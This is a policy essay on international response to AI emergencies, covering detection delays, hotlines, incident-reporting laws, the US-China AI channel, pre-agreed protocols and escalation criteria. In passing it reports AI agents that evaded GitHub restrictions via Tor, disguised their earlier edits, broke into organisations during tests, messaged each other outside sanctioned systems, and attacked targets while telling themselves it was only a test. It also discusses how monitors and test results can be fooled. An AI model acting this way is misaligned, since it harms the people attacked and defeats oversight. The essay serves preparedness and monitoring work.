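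Detection therefore took about three days and containment took an hour. Even that detection depended partly on luck, because the agent was using Tor to get around GitHub's restrictions, and a less conspicuous route might not have set off the alert. AISI acknowledges that its general monitoring caught the traffic after the fact, and that real-time monitoring designed for the exercise could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

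Outsiders looking at the code could also tell that something was wrong, but they had little reason to connect it with a government test in Britain. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered adopting a new identity.

An hour is an optimistic figure for a cross-border emergency, because AISI controlled the test machines and could stop the runs without asking a company or another government. Other testers have taken far longer to notice an incident. The Hacker News (2026) reports that three of Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during security tests, with the first break-in in April 2026. Anthropic discovered the break-ins more than two months after the first one, when it reviewed 141,006 past runs in response to the Hugging Face attack.

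### When a faster hotline helps

Suppose an AI agent run by a company in country A slips malicious code into a software library that programmers in country B maintain. The next version goes out to thousands of users in five days. Nobody notices the code for nine days, and the two governments then take two more days to have it removed. In a second case, an AI service that schedules electricity for countries B and C fails, and the lights go out at once. The figures are invented.

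| Step | Hidden code, hours | Visible power failure, hours |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 216 | 0 |
| Verify | 12 | 2 |
| Notify | 12 | 1 |
| Consult | 16 | 30 |
| Decide | 6 | 6 |
| Act | 2 | 3 |
| **Total** | **264** | **42** |

The response to the hidden code takes 264 hours, or 11 days. A hotline that cut notification from 12 hours to two would save ten hours, leaving 254. Better monitoring that found the code after two days instead of nine would save 168 hours, leaving 96. Of the two, only the monitoring would allow the code to be removed before the release at hour 120. Even if the governments completed every later step instantly, they would be four days late, because detection alone takes nine days.

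In general, if a response takes *T* hours in total, a measure that saves *s* hours changes the outcome only when the response window *W* falls between the two totals:

T − s < W < T

The hotline would help only if the window ended between hour 254 and hour 264, while the monitoring would help if it ended at any point between hour 96 and hour 264. The rule assumes a single deadline. If harm grows by the hour, as it would once users had installed the library, saving ten hours always prevents some of it.

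In the power failure, better monitoring would save no time. The grid operators know at once that the power is off, and engineers quickly trace the fault to the AI service. The governments then disagree about the remedy. B wants the provider, which is based in A, to shut the service down everywhere, while C fears that a shutdown would cut power to its hospitals. Their talks take 30 of the 42 hours. If they had agreed on a remedy beforehand, the response could have taken 12 hours.

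Even when a failure is visible, fixing it does not always require governments to agree. CrowdStrike, for example, withdrew its faulty update on its own authority. Consultation becomes the longest delay when everyone can see the problem but the remedy would harm someone who has to consent to it.

### Can AI do the watching?

AI might also shorten detection, since it can read logs far faster than people. Hugging Face used an AI-assisted process to reconstruct the July attack because doing it by hand was impractical, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. After its own alert, AISI combined automated scanning of the agents' transcripts with expert analysis. If such tools ran all the time, detection might take minutes, and diplomacy would again be the slowest part of the response.

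In both cases, though, the tools searched only after people knew something was wrong. During the attack on Hugging Face, several security systems had produced signals, but nobody gave them enough priority or connected them. The safeguards of the Claude models that Hugging Face used for its analysis then hindered the investigation, because they treated studying an attack the same way as launching one.

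Looking back through old records is also expensive. OpenAI is spending more than US$500,000 a day on its review of agent activity, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* (2026). Smaller developers could not afford that. People also don't watch closely for behaviour they believe to be impossible. OpenAI has disclosed that when Irregular, an outside testing company, ran exercises that were supposed to be cut off from the public internet, OpenAI's models reached it anyway.

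A monitor may also misread what it sees. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated AISI's exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. A monitor that accepted such reasoning would conclude that the people under attack were not real and would raise no alarm.

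AISI (2026) found that telling the model its target was a real and unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The lower rate could mean that the newer models are safer, or that they behave better when they suspect a test. This matters for detection because developers use test results to judge how closely to watch a model once it is in use, and they may watch it too little if it behaves well only when it suspects a test.

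Monitoring an agent's actions avoids part of this problem. The alert about Tor worked regardless of what Mythos 5 believed about its targets. AI monitors will probably speed up detection most for conspicuous behaviour like this, and least when each of an agent's steps looks like ordinary work.

### Who sees the warning signs

Intelligence agencies use a method called *indications and warning* to detect threats early. Analysts list the observable steps that would come before an attack, such as an army moving fuel and field hospitals towards a border, and watch for several of them together. In 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, published a report on indications and warning of loss of control. The incidents of 2026 suggest some signs that a list for loss of control might include.

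| Possible sign | Incident | Who could have seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network | AISI test | AISI |
| New accounts pressing for the same code change | AISI test | GitHub and the project's maintainer |
| Failed attempts on one agency, then entry into another | Medicare portal | OpenAI, and each agency for its own part |
| Agents exchanging messages on a system not meant for it | Hugging Face attack | OpenAI |

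The warning signs are scattered among companies, agencies and volunteers, often in different countries, and each may look trivial to the one person who sees it. The signs are also untested, because no catastrophic loss of control has happened yet, whereas analysts of military attacks can check their lists of warning signs against past wars. Nobody has published how often the signs of losing control appear in harmless runs.

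Sharing such signs across borders could save more time than the ten hours saved by the hotline. In Mandiant's figures, about a third of victims learned of an intrusion from an outside organisation, and Services Australia learned of the Medicare break-in from OpenAI's email. Suppose that in the hidden-code case, programmers in country C had caught the same agent tampering with another project on the second day, and C's government had immediately warned B. B would have started its 48 hours of work a week earlier and removed the code on the fourth day, before the release.

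## How long notification and consultation take

A government that spots a dangerous AI agent abroad can warn another country in minutes if it knows whom to call. Agreeing on the facts and on a joint response takes longer. The second premise of the argument against diplomacy, that governments need days to notify one another, consult and decide, may therefore be true of consulting and deciding but not of notifying.

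### How fast a message can travel

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a long letter from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took about 12 hours to reach President Kennedy in full translation. The two governments set up a direct teletype line the following year, and the two men's successors exchanged about 20 messages over it during the Six-Day War of June 1967.

Washington and Moscow later added a line for routine messages. Under a 1987 agreement, each runs a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which sends and receives arms control notifications around the clock. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, notes that people often propose these centres as a model for AI. The centres' messages are short and follow a set format, so nobody has to work out what to include during a crisis.

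Other official lines are much slower. The Defense Telephone Link between the American and Chinese militaries needs 48 hours' notice for a call, according to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a proposal by Karson and Koh from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. Suppose countries A and B in the invented payments case had only such a link, and B asked for a call as soon as its engineers had traced the traffic, eight hours after the fault. The two governments would first have spoken 56 hours after the fault and 38 hours after the missed settlement.

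### What the law requires

Companies are often the first to know about an AI incident, and a government cannot pass on news of one before it learns of it. The table lists the main AI reporting deadlines as of December 2026 and, for comparison, one rule each from cybersecurity, nuclear safety and public health.

| Rule | Longest time allowed | When the clock starts | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
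| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious incidents | The company becomes aware of the incident | Regulator in the EU country where it happened |
| EU code of practice, most advanced general-purpose models | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The company becomes aware that its model was involved | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national regulators |
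| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The company discovers the incident | State Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour rule, a suitable authority such as the police |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | 72 hours | The company determines that an incident occurred | An office in the state's financial regulator |
| Cyber: EU NIS2 Directive | 24 hours for an early warning, 72 hours for a fuller report | The organisation becomes aware of a significant incident | National cyber authority or response team |
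| Nuclear: Early Notification Convention | "Forthwith", with no number of hours | An accident releases radiation that may cross a border | Countries that may be affected and the International Atomic Energy Agency |
| Health: International Health Regulations | 48 hours to assess an urgent event, then 24 hours to notify | National authorities receive a report of the event | World Health Organization (WHO) |

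The rules in the first two rows are weaker than they look. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or later, and the code of practice binds only companies that have signed it.

In all four AI rows, the deadline is counted from when the company knows something, so the detection delay doesn't count. In the invented case where nobody notices malicious code for nine days, a company with a 15-day deadline could legally report it on day 24. For the Australian Medicare portal, a 15-day limit counted from OpenAI's own record of the break-in would have expired 69 days after the break-in, which is still two weeks before OpenAI's email.

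The time limit in the European code also leaves out part of the time needed for verification. It starts when a company learns that its model was involved, which may be well after the company learns that something has gone wrong.

Most of these reports go to a regulator in the place that made the rule. The EU's rules can require an American company to report to a European authority, but they don't require that authority to warn India or Brazil. Under NIS2, a national authority that receives a report must also inform other EU countries affected by the incident. Of the rules in the table, only the nuclear and health rules require governments around the world to report events to other countries or international bodies.

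Reporting thresholds matter as much as deadlines. California's law counts a developer's loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, which compromised data but hurt nobody, would not meet that threshold. A separate clause, on models that deceive their developers in ways that raise the risk of catastrophe, might still cover it.

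Governments have often been slower than such rules require. The Chernobyl reactor exploded at 01:23 on 26 April 1986. Soviet television first mentioned the accident on the evening of 28 April, about 67 hours later, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. The nuclear convention was a response to the accident and followed within five months.

The health rules were already in force when the health authority in Wuhan published a notice about unexplained pneumonia on 31 December 2019. WHO staff found the notice online, asked China for details on 1 January and received them on 3 January, although the regulations call for at least a first reply within 24 hours. WHO's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January but could not agree whether the outbreak was an international emergency. It met again on 30 January, and WHO declared an emergency that day. The official answer came three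 days after the notice, and the declaration came 27 days after that. Epidemics grow over weeks, which leaves some room for such delays, but only some AI emergencies would develop that slowly.

### The missile that India fired by accident

At 18:43 on 9 March 2022, Pakistan's air defences picked up a fast object over northern India. It turned towards Pakistan, crossed the border and came down near the town of Mian Channu at 18:50. The object was a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile that the Indian air force had launched by mistake. According to Pakistan's military, it carried no warhead. It damaged some property but killed nobody.

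India didn't warn Pakistan over the hotline between the two countries' heads of military operations, which their staffs use every week. Pakistan's military publicly described the incident on the evening of 10 March. India's defence ministry acknowledged it on the evening of 11 March, about two days after the launch, and blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. In August, after an inquiry, India dismissed three air force officers for departing from standard procedures.

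The missile flew for seven minutes, so no call could have stopped it. Pakistan then had to decide whether a nuclear-armed neighbour had attacked it, and for two days it had no official explanation. A call on the first evening would have reached Pakistan while it was still deciding.

A 2005 agreement commits the two countries to notify each other before ballistic missile tests. It didn't cover the BrahMos, which is a cruise missile, and in any case a country can't give advance notice of a launch it hasn't planned.

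An accident with an AI agent could look like an attack in the same way, and the country where the agent runs would be in the best position to explain it. But the AI case would be harder in two respects. The Indian air force owned the missile and had the means to know it had been fired, whereas a government may not know what a private company's agents are doing. Pakistan could also track the missile on radar and see where it came from, while engineers may need hours or days to trace an agent that works through rented servers in several countries.

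### Whether anyone answers

A hotline also works only if the other side answers. Karson and Koh report that American calls to Beijing went unanswered in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and in 2001, when an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island. China also left the defence link unused in August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and in early 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. China never formally suspended the link, but leaving it unused signalled displeasure, as did cancelling related military talks after the Pelosi visit.

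These cases don't show how often hotlines fail, because the news reports unanswered calls during a crisis but not routine answered ones. All four also involved a political quarrel in which one side thought the other had wronged it. China might be more willing to answer a call about a malfunction that threatened both countries, but less willing if the malfunctioning agents were American and had just shut down a Chinese port.

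A call may achieve little if the person who answers doesn't control the danger. On 7 February 2018, several hundred fighters advanced on a post in eastern Syria that held American troops. American officers called their Russian counterparts on a line that the two militaries kept open to avoid clashes. The Russians said that the fighters were not theirs. Many of the attackers worked for Wagner, a private Russian military company, and American aircraft killed a large number of them. An official who answers a call about a private company's AI agents could likewise be unable to stop them.

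### How soon governments meet and decide

Ambassadors to the UN Security Council work in New York and ambassadors to NATO work in Brussels, so each body can meet within hours. The table lists four emergencies in which one or both met quickly.

| Event | First meeting | First joint finding or decision |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea invades South Korea, June 1950 | Security Council, within a day | The same day, a demand that the North withdraw; two days later, a call for military help |
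| Terrorist attacks on the United States, 11 September 2001 | NATO and the Security Council, by the next day | NATO invoked its mutual defence clause the next day, on a condition that it lifted after three weeks |
| Russia invades Ukraine, 24 February 2022 | Security Council, already in session | None; Russia vetoed a draft resolution the next day |
| A missile kills two people in Przewodów, Poland, 15 November 2022 | NATO ambassadors, the next morning | Within a day, a preliminary finding that it was probably a stray Ukrainian air defence missile |

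The Council met quickly each time, but the outcome depended on whether its members agreed. In 1950 it could act because the Soviet Union, which had a veto, was boycotting its meetings, whereas in 2022 Russia was present and could use its veto. If a permanent member objected to the remedy in an AI emergency, an estimate of "days" would be too optimistic, because the Council might never decide.

After the September 11 attacks in 2001, NATO's members agreed on a principle before they agreed on the facts. Within about a day, they declared that they would treat the attacks as an attack on all of them if they had been directed from abroad. The allies confirmed on 2 October that this condition had been met, after American officials had presented their evidence.

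The Polish case is the most encouraging of the four. Many people at first suspected a Russian strike on a NATO member, but the allies corrected that impression in less than a day because they were already watching the airspace and shared what they had seen. In an AI incident, the evidence could be one company's logs, and governments might have no shared observations to compare. All four events were also among the most visible and alarming of their time, whereas an odd pattern of payment requests would be unlikely to prompt ambassadors to meet in the middle of the night.

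### The American and Chinese channel for AI incidents

The United States and China have agreed to set up a communication line specifically for AI. On 20 September 2026, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. He left chip export controls out of the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). President Xi Jinping visited the United States from 23 to 25 September, and on 26 September both governments published what they had agreed.

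*China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives China's version. According to the statement, the two countries will hold a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" about risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and will establish "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The statement also includes a promise of a separate memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries.

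The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), it announced that the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese statement uses "AI" throughout. The two governments probably mean the same thing, since "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for the technology, but they have not yet settled on a common term.

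The announcement came less than a week after the proposal, but building the channel is taking longer. Brown (2026) reported in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* that, a week after the announcement, Bessent still described the notification process as something he planned to propose. He thought Beijing would agree, partly because Kimi, a Chinese model, had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. The talks had covered uncontrolled agents as well as terrorists or criminals who might use AI for cyber or biological attacks.

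Bessent gave more detail in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The direct channel would let either country promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

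Read literally, that wording covers only a country's own models, whereas China's phrase, "AI incidents", has no such limit. The difference could matter in a case like Kimi's, where a company in one country received data from a model made in the other. It could matter more for models that anyone can download, because a model may misbehave in a country that neither built it nor was harmed by it.

Trump and Xi met again for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) has a different emphasis, but the two accounts are compatible, since a president can reject worldwide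 rules and still accept a few bilateral ones. The agreement is a plan to establish guardrails, and neither account describes a channel that is ready for use. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December.

### What the two governments have not settled

Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, public statements still did not reveal who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) lists these gaps and summarises a critique by Christopher LaRoche in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. LaRoche cites Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow as a precedent, but objects that the United States and China have not agreed which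 incidents are serious enough to report or what each should do when a report arrives. Without such an agreement, one side could mistake a technical fault for an attack.

Suppose an American company's AI agent gets into a Chinese hospital's database for an hour and copies nothing. If that counts as a serious incident, the channel may carry so many alerts that its staff stop treating them as urgent. If it doesn't count, and Chinese engineers find the intrusion themselves, it will look as if the US government hid it. Either threshold could work if both governments know which one applies.

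In September, American and Chinese security experts warned that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave either government minutes to decide whether the other had attacked it (Baptista and Chen, 2026, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*). Besides a hotline, they proposed putting nuclear systems off limits and requiring human control over consequential cyberattacks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*. Those two rules would take effect before an incident, when there is still time to negotiate.

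Al-Sayed raises the more basic objection that a copy of the nuclear centres would be pointless unless governments also regulated AI companies and held them accountable. The nuclear centres work because each government reports on weapons it owns and understands. The most advanced AI belongs to private companies, and the American government relies largely on them to share information voluntarily. Some of this year's break-ins became public only because the companies reported them.

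The state laws in the table illustrate her point. A developer in California has up to 15 days to report most incidents to a state office. Unless the developer had also told the federal government, that office would have to pass the news on before U.S. officials could warn China.

Karson and Koh accept that both countries have weak systems for reporting incidents at home, but they would still start on the channel now because it will take time to set up and the risks are growing. A voluntary channel also costs little. This seems right, though the channel would help only with incidents that a government knows about, not with those a company has kept to itself.

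### A telephone line or a standing dialogue

Karson and Koh propose a narrow channel between American and Chinese civilian agencies. The State Department would run the American side with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main point of contact with AI developers. China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's lead AI regulator. Staff would exchange routine messages between emergencies so that the people and equipment were ready when one came. The channel would carry only technical facts, and would exclude accusations, intelligence and incidents that were clearly the work of a state.

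That restriction should make the channel easier to agree on and harder to draw into a dispute. But the receiving government will want to know whether an incident was deliberate. A government that reports "our company's agents have malfunctioned" is giving a technical fact and also denying intent, and the receiver has to decide whether to believe it.

Regular contact might make such a message more credible. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, recommends a standing body in which the two countries would develop shared definitions, exchange information about risks, agree on how to notify each other and review incidents afterwards. Its subgroups would include technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists. The shared definitions would address LaRoche's complaint, because officials would agree on what counts as an incident before one occurred.

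Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea and in the air. They argue that such talks last when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides gain something. The agreement's history gives this mixed support. It was three years old when the planes collided near Hainan, yet telephone calls still went unanswered. China cancelled the talks in August 2022 after the Pelosi visit, and they resumed only in 2024. The agreement has lasted more than 25 years, but the talks have been least available when relations were worst.

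Talks on AI have a shorter and thinner record. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024, but no second round followed under President Biden. Both leaders' personal backing helped start the new dialogue but could also make it fragile. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the working-level mechanisms agreed in September as an attempt to make the relationship less dependent on the two leaders. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, EconoTimes reports, but warned that distrust could hold back even that.

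### How much of the premise holds

A message takes minutes when both sides have a communication line, people to staff it and a reason to use it, so the premise that diplomacy is slow is wrong about notification. People and procedures caused India's two days of silence, since the line to Pakistan was working. Long delays before notification are still common, and they will remain likely in AI emergencies as long as governments depend on companies to tell them what has happened.

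The premise that diplomacy is slow is partly true of consultation. Allies who shared their evidence reached a preliminary account of the missile in Poland within a day, but the United States and China do not yet have a comparable arrangement for AI. The premise is strongest for joint decisions. NATO and the Security Council took about a day to make them when their members agreed, and a single veto could block them altogether.

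A better hotline would therefore not rescue the banks in the invented case. Replacing B's six-hour search for a contact with a ten-minute call would shorten the response from 44 hours to about 38. The talks and the ministers' decision would take as long as before, so the agents would still be running 20 hours after the missed settlement.

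## Procedures agreed before the emergency

In the invented payments case, consultation and ministerial decisions took 28 of the 44 hours. Governments could do much of that work before an emergency by agreeing on a *standing protocol*, a procedure that specifies what the parties will do once stated conditions arise.

| Arrangement | What it settles in advance | What people still do during the event |
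|---|---|---|
| Standing protocol | What the parties will do, and under which conditions | Check whether the conditions hold |
| Pre-delegated authority | Who may decide | Decide what to do |
| Automatic halt | The stop and the measurement that sets it off | Decide when to restart |

Governments can combine human and automated steps. For instance, a protocol might name the official who confirms that its conditions hold and let a machine carry out the first step.

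### How a protocol saves time

Talks during an emergency are slow partly because each government already knows what it would lose under a remedy. In the invented case, A knows on Tuesday that its own company will have to stop work, so it asks to see the logs. A year earlier, A could not have known whether the next faulty agents would be its own or someone else's, so it had reason to agree to terms it could accept in either position. A country that hosts most of the leading AI companies has less reason to do so, because it can expect to receive most of the requests.

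Governments can also agree on a conditional rule even if they disagree about how likely the condition is. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) traces this idea to the "if-then commitments" of AI companies, which promise particular safeguards if a model reaches a particular capability. A government that thinks runaway agents are improbable gives up little by promising to suspend any that appear.

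A usable protocol needs at least five parts. The right-hand column shows what A, B, C and D might have agreed.

| Part | What it settles | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | When the protocol applies | AI agents hosted in one country disrupt payments in two others |
| Contact | Who tells whom | A duty officer in each country, reachable at any hour |
| First action | What happens at once | The host country suspends the agents' access to payment systems |
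| Time limit | When the action lapses | After 24 hours, unless both sides renew it |
| Review | How the parties correct mistakes | A joint examination of the logs within a month |

With this protocol, B's engineers would still need eight hours to detect the problem and trace it to A. Suppose reaching A's duty officer then takes half an hour, checking the trigger takes one hour and cutting off the agents takes two. The response ends after 11.5 hours, at 13:30 on Tuesday, and the banks settle on time. This assumes A's officer has the legal power to suspend the agents, which a protocol between governments does not create by itself.

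### The central banks' swap lines

The best-documented example of such a procedure is the central bank *swap line*. Banks outside the United States borrow and lend huge sums in dollars, which their own central banks can't create. When private lenders stop supplying dollars, a swap line lets a foreign central bank get them from the Federal Reserve, the American central bank.

Suppose the European Central Bank needs $11 billion for a week when one euro costs $1.10. It gives the Federal Reserve €10 billion, takes the dollars and lends them to European banks against collateral. A week later it returns the $11 billion with interest and gets back its €10 billion, even if the exchange rate has moved. If a European bank fails to repay its loan, the European Central Bank bears the loss.

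The Federal Reserve opened the first of these crisis lines, to the European and Swiss central banks, on 12 December 2007, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Central Bank Currency Swaps Tracker*. It added others case by case and had 14 by late 2008. In the week that the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the Federal Reserve's policy committee gave a subcommittee pre-delegated authority to open and enlarge lines without a full vote.

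The lines expired in February 2010. Three months later, when Europe's debt crisis caused another dollar shortage, the Federal Reserve reopened five of them. In October 2013, the central banks involved made them permanent. The Federal Reserve's *Frequently asked questions* page explains that expiry dates had left markets unsure whether the banks would renew the lines.

The test came in March 2020, when the pandemic set off a worldwide rush for dollars. Choi, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Fed's Central Bank Swap Lines and FIMA Repo Facility*, set out the sequence:

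- On 15 March, the Federal Reserve and its five permanent partners halved the margin they charged, from 0.5 to 0.25 percentage points above a benchmark rate, and added 84-day loans to the usual seven-day ones.
- On 19 March, the Federal Reserve opened temporary lines to nine more central banks, all of which had held one in 2008.
- On 20 March, the permanent partners moved from weekly to daily offers of seven-day loans.

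The network, which had taken until late 2008 to assemble, was back in place within five days. Lending through it peaked at $449 billion in late May. The comparison with 2008 slightly overstates the protocol's benefit, because the earlier crisis had built up over many months and officials in 2020 remembered what had worked. But the nine temporary lines suggest that even a lapsed agreement saves time, since both sides already have the text and know each other.

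The lines also seem to have worked. Choi and colleagues report that the cost of borrowing dollars rose significantly less for currencies whose central banks had a line, but they warn that so many measures took effect at once that nobody can isolate the effect of any one. For the permanent partners, the money calmed markets more when it arrived than the announcements did. Three-month borrowing still stayed expensive for some time, partly because banks filled their own reserves before lending to companies and investment funds.

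The lines are looser than the five-part model in two respects. First, they have no numerical trigger. Instead, the fee makes the dollars more expensive than private loans in normal times, so banks have little reason to ask for them until markets are under stress. Second, each central bank can refuse any request at any time, so a line provides only a prepared way to reach agreement and a strong expectation that the other side will say yes.

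### Would AI rivals meet the same conditions?

Swap lines are easy to agree on partly because each needs the consent of only two central banks. Both gain, because a dollar shortage abroad soon raises borrowing costs in America, and in 2020 foreign banks sent some of the dollars back to their American branches. Each swap is also reversed on a fixed date. Finally, the Federal Reserve can supply the dollars that all the other central banks lack, which is why Wang (2026), in *The Federal Reserve as the World's Unofficial Central Bank*, describes it as the global lender of last resort.

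Political trust also matters. The People's Bank of China was not among the 14 partners and has built its own network of swap lines, which 17 countries have used. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that even lines between friendly countries drew domestic criticism, with American legislators accusing the Federal Reserve of bailing out foreign banks in 2008.

The United States and China would meet some of these conditions for an AI protocol. The two governments could agree on a great deal, since most of the leading developers are in their countries. But those developers are private companies, and neither government can withdraw a model's weights once a company has published them.

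The interests of the United States and China only partly overlap. Both would want to stop agents that were disabling banks everywhere, but each might also welcome an accident that forced the other's best company to shut down. Wilkinson and colleagues see little room for enforceable agreements now, because the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry through a treaty and China cannot accept outside inspection of confidential weights and training methods.

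Some actions are easier to reverse than others. A government can suspend a company's agents for a day and then reconnect them, at a cost both sides could estimate beforehand, but it cannot take back logs that reveal how a model works. Rivals would therefore do better to start with short suspensions that expire automatically and share technical secrets later. B could also verify a suspension itself, because the payment requests would stop, much as a central bank can see that its dollars have arrived.

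### Ready-made agreements

The Chatham House paper on AI crises recommends that governments draft "off-the-shelf" agreements now and adopt them when a crisis makes agreement possible. Governments have to settle the scope, main obligations and wording in the draft. The rest should be modular, so that they can pick the parts that fit the sector and the kind of harm. The agreement should rely on existing enforcement bodies where possible. Pre-agreed "red lines" would activate particular procedures, such as threat reports when someone uses AI to design a biological weapon.

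The model is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which cut the use of hydrofluorocarbons, a family of powerful greenhouse gases. American-led drafters had a full text ready years before governments were willing to adopt it. The amendment is a good example of preparation but not of emergency speed, since it entered into force only in 2019. An unsigned draft would not have helped B's banks by Tuesday evening. It is better suited to the months after a crisis, which are the paper's main concern.

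Chatham House's other suggestion, that international organisations write procedures for their own staff, is better suited to the first hours. They can do this without waiting for a treaty. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, already has crisis arrangements that it could extend to shocks caused by AI, and the UN's technology office could write a procedure for cross-border incidents.

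### Choosing a trigger

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, found no clear threshold at which loss of control should set off an emergency response. AI companies' safety frameworks also differed on when to escalate a risk. The study recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, and that developers write escalation procedures and train staff to use them. It also warns that containment may fail if the system has gained control of substantial resources before anyone notices, a risk that applies to every protocol.

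The most detailed proposal for a trigger is *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026), from the non-profit Arcadia Impact. It compares AI laws with emergency rules in health, finance, nuclear safety and other fields, and draws eight questions from the comparison.

| Question | Result if the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Was AI a cause? | Continue |
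| Is the system in scope? (No field is excluded, not even defence.) | Continue |
| Does an immediate trigger apply? | Escalate |
| Is the incident part of a pattern? | Assess the related incidents together |
| Has it done severe or catastrophic harm of a recognised kind? | Escalate |
| Does stopping its spread require other countries? | Escalate |
| Will permanent harm have consequences abroad? | Escalate |
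| Was it a near miss that revealed a poorly controlled danger? | Send an alert |

Three situations trigger a response immediately: a model has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; someone has taken the weights of a dangerous model and nobody has confirmed that they are contained; or a developer cannot confirm that it can correct or shut down its system. None of these triggers requires proof of harm. Gomez and Machado explain why in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* A developer may see its weights being stolen but cannot see what the thief does next, so waiting for confirmed harm may delay the response until it is too late to intervene.

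The criteria also have a rule for uncertainty. Gomez and colleagues define *D* as the share of the situation before the incident that responders cannot restore, from 0 for full recovery to 1 for none. Since nobody knows *D* at first, officials act on the highest value that the first reports allow and revise it later. If the reports allow anything from 0.1 to 0.7, officials act on 0.7. This favours early escalation but also causes more false alarms.

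The team applied its method to ten documented incidents and judged that five warranted escalation, two warranted an alert and three warranted no international action. The five included the 2025 spying campaign that used Claude. An incident in which an agent publicly attacked a software maintainer for rejecting its code warranted only an alert. The team accepts that other assessors might decide some cases differently.

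The invented payments case would probably qualify. No immediate trigger applies, because the company can still switch its agents off, but B and C cannot stop the failures without A. The criteria supply the first part of a protocol but leave open what A must then do, because they let each government respond under its own laws. Gruetzemacher's severity classes, with their lists of measures, could help specify the first action.

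### China's four phases

China is fitting AI into its existing general emergency procedure. Its Emergency Response Law divides emergency work into prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. In February 2025, the national emergency plan listed AI security among the dangers to monitor and prevent, along with earthquakes and infectious diseases.

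In September 2025, the national standards committee TC260 issued an emergency guide for companies that offer generative AI. According to Zhang and colleagues, the guide sorts incidents, including AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models, into ten categories and four levels of severity. It also recommends automated monitoring of model inputs and outputs and proposes measures for all four phases.

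Zhang and colleagues think the structure is sound but preparation for catastrophes remains underdeveloped, because China's rules deal mostly with harmful content and ordinary security problems. They want regulators to require each leading developer to test for dangerous capabilities and state in advance what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. Developers would also have a dedicated line to the authorities, and companies that rent out computing power would watch for AI systems copying themselves. In the response phase, a developer would restrict access to the model, as Google did on a small scale in February 2024 when it stopped Gemini from generating images of people.

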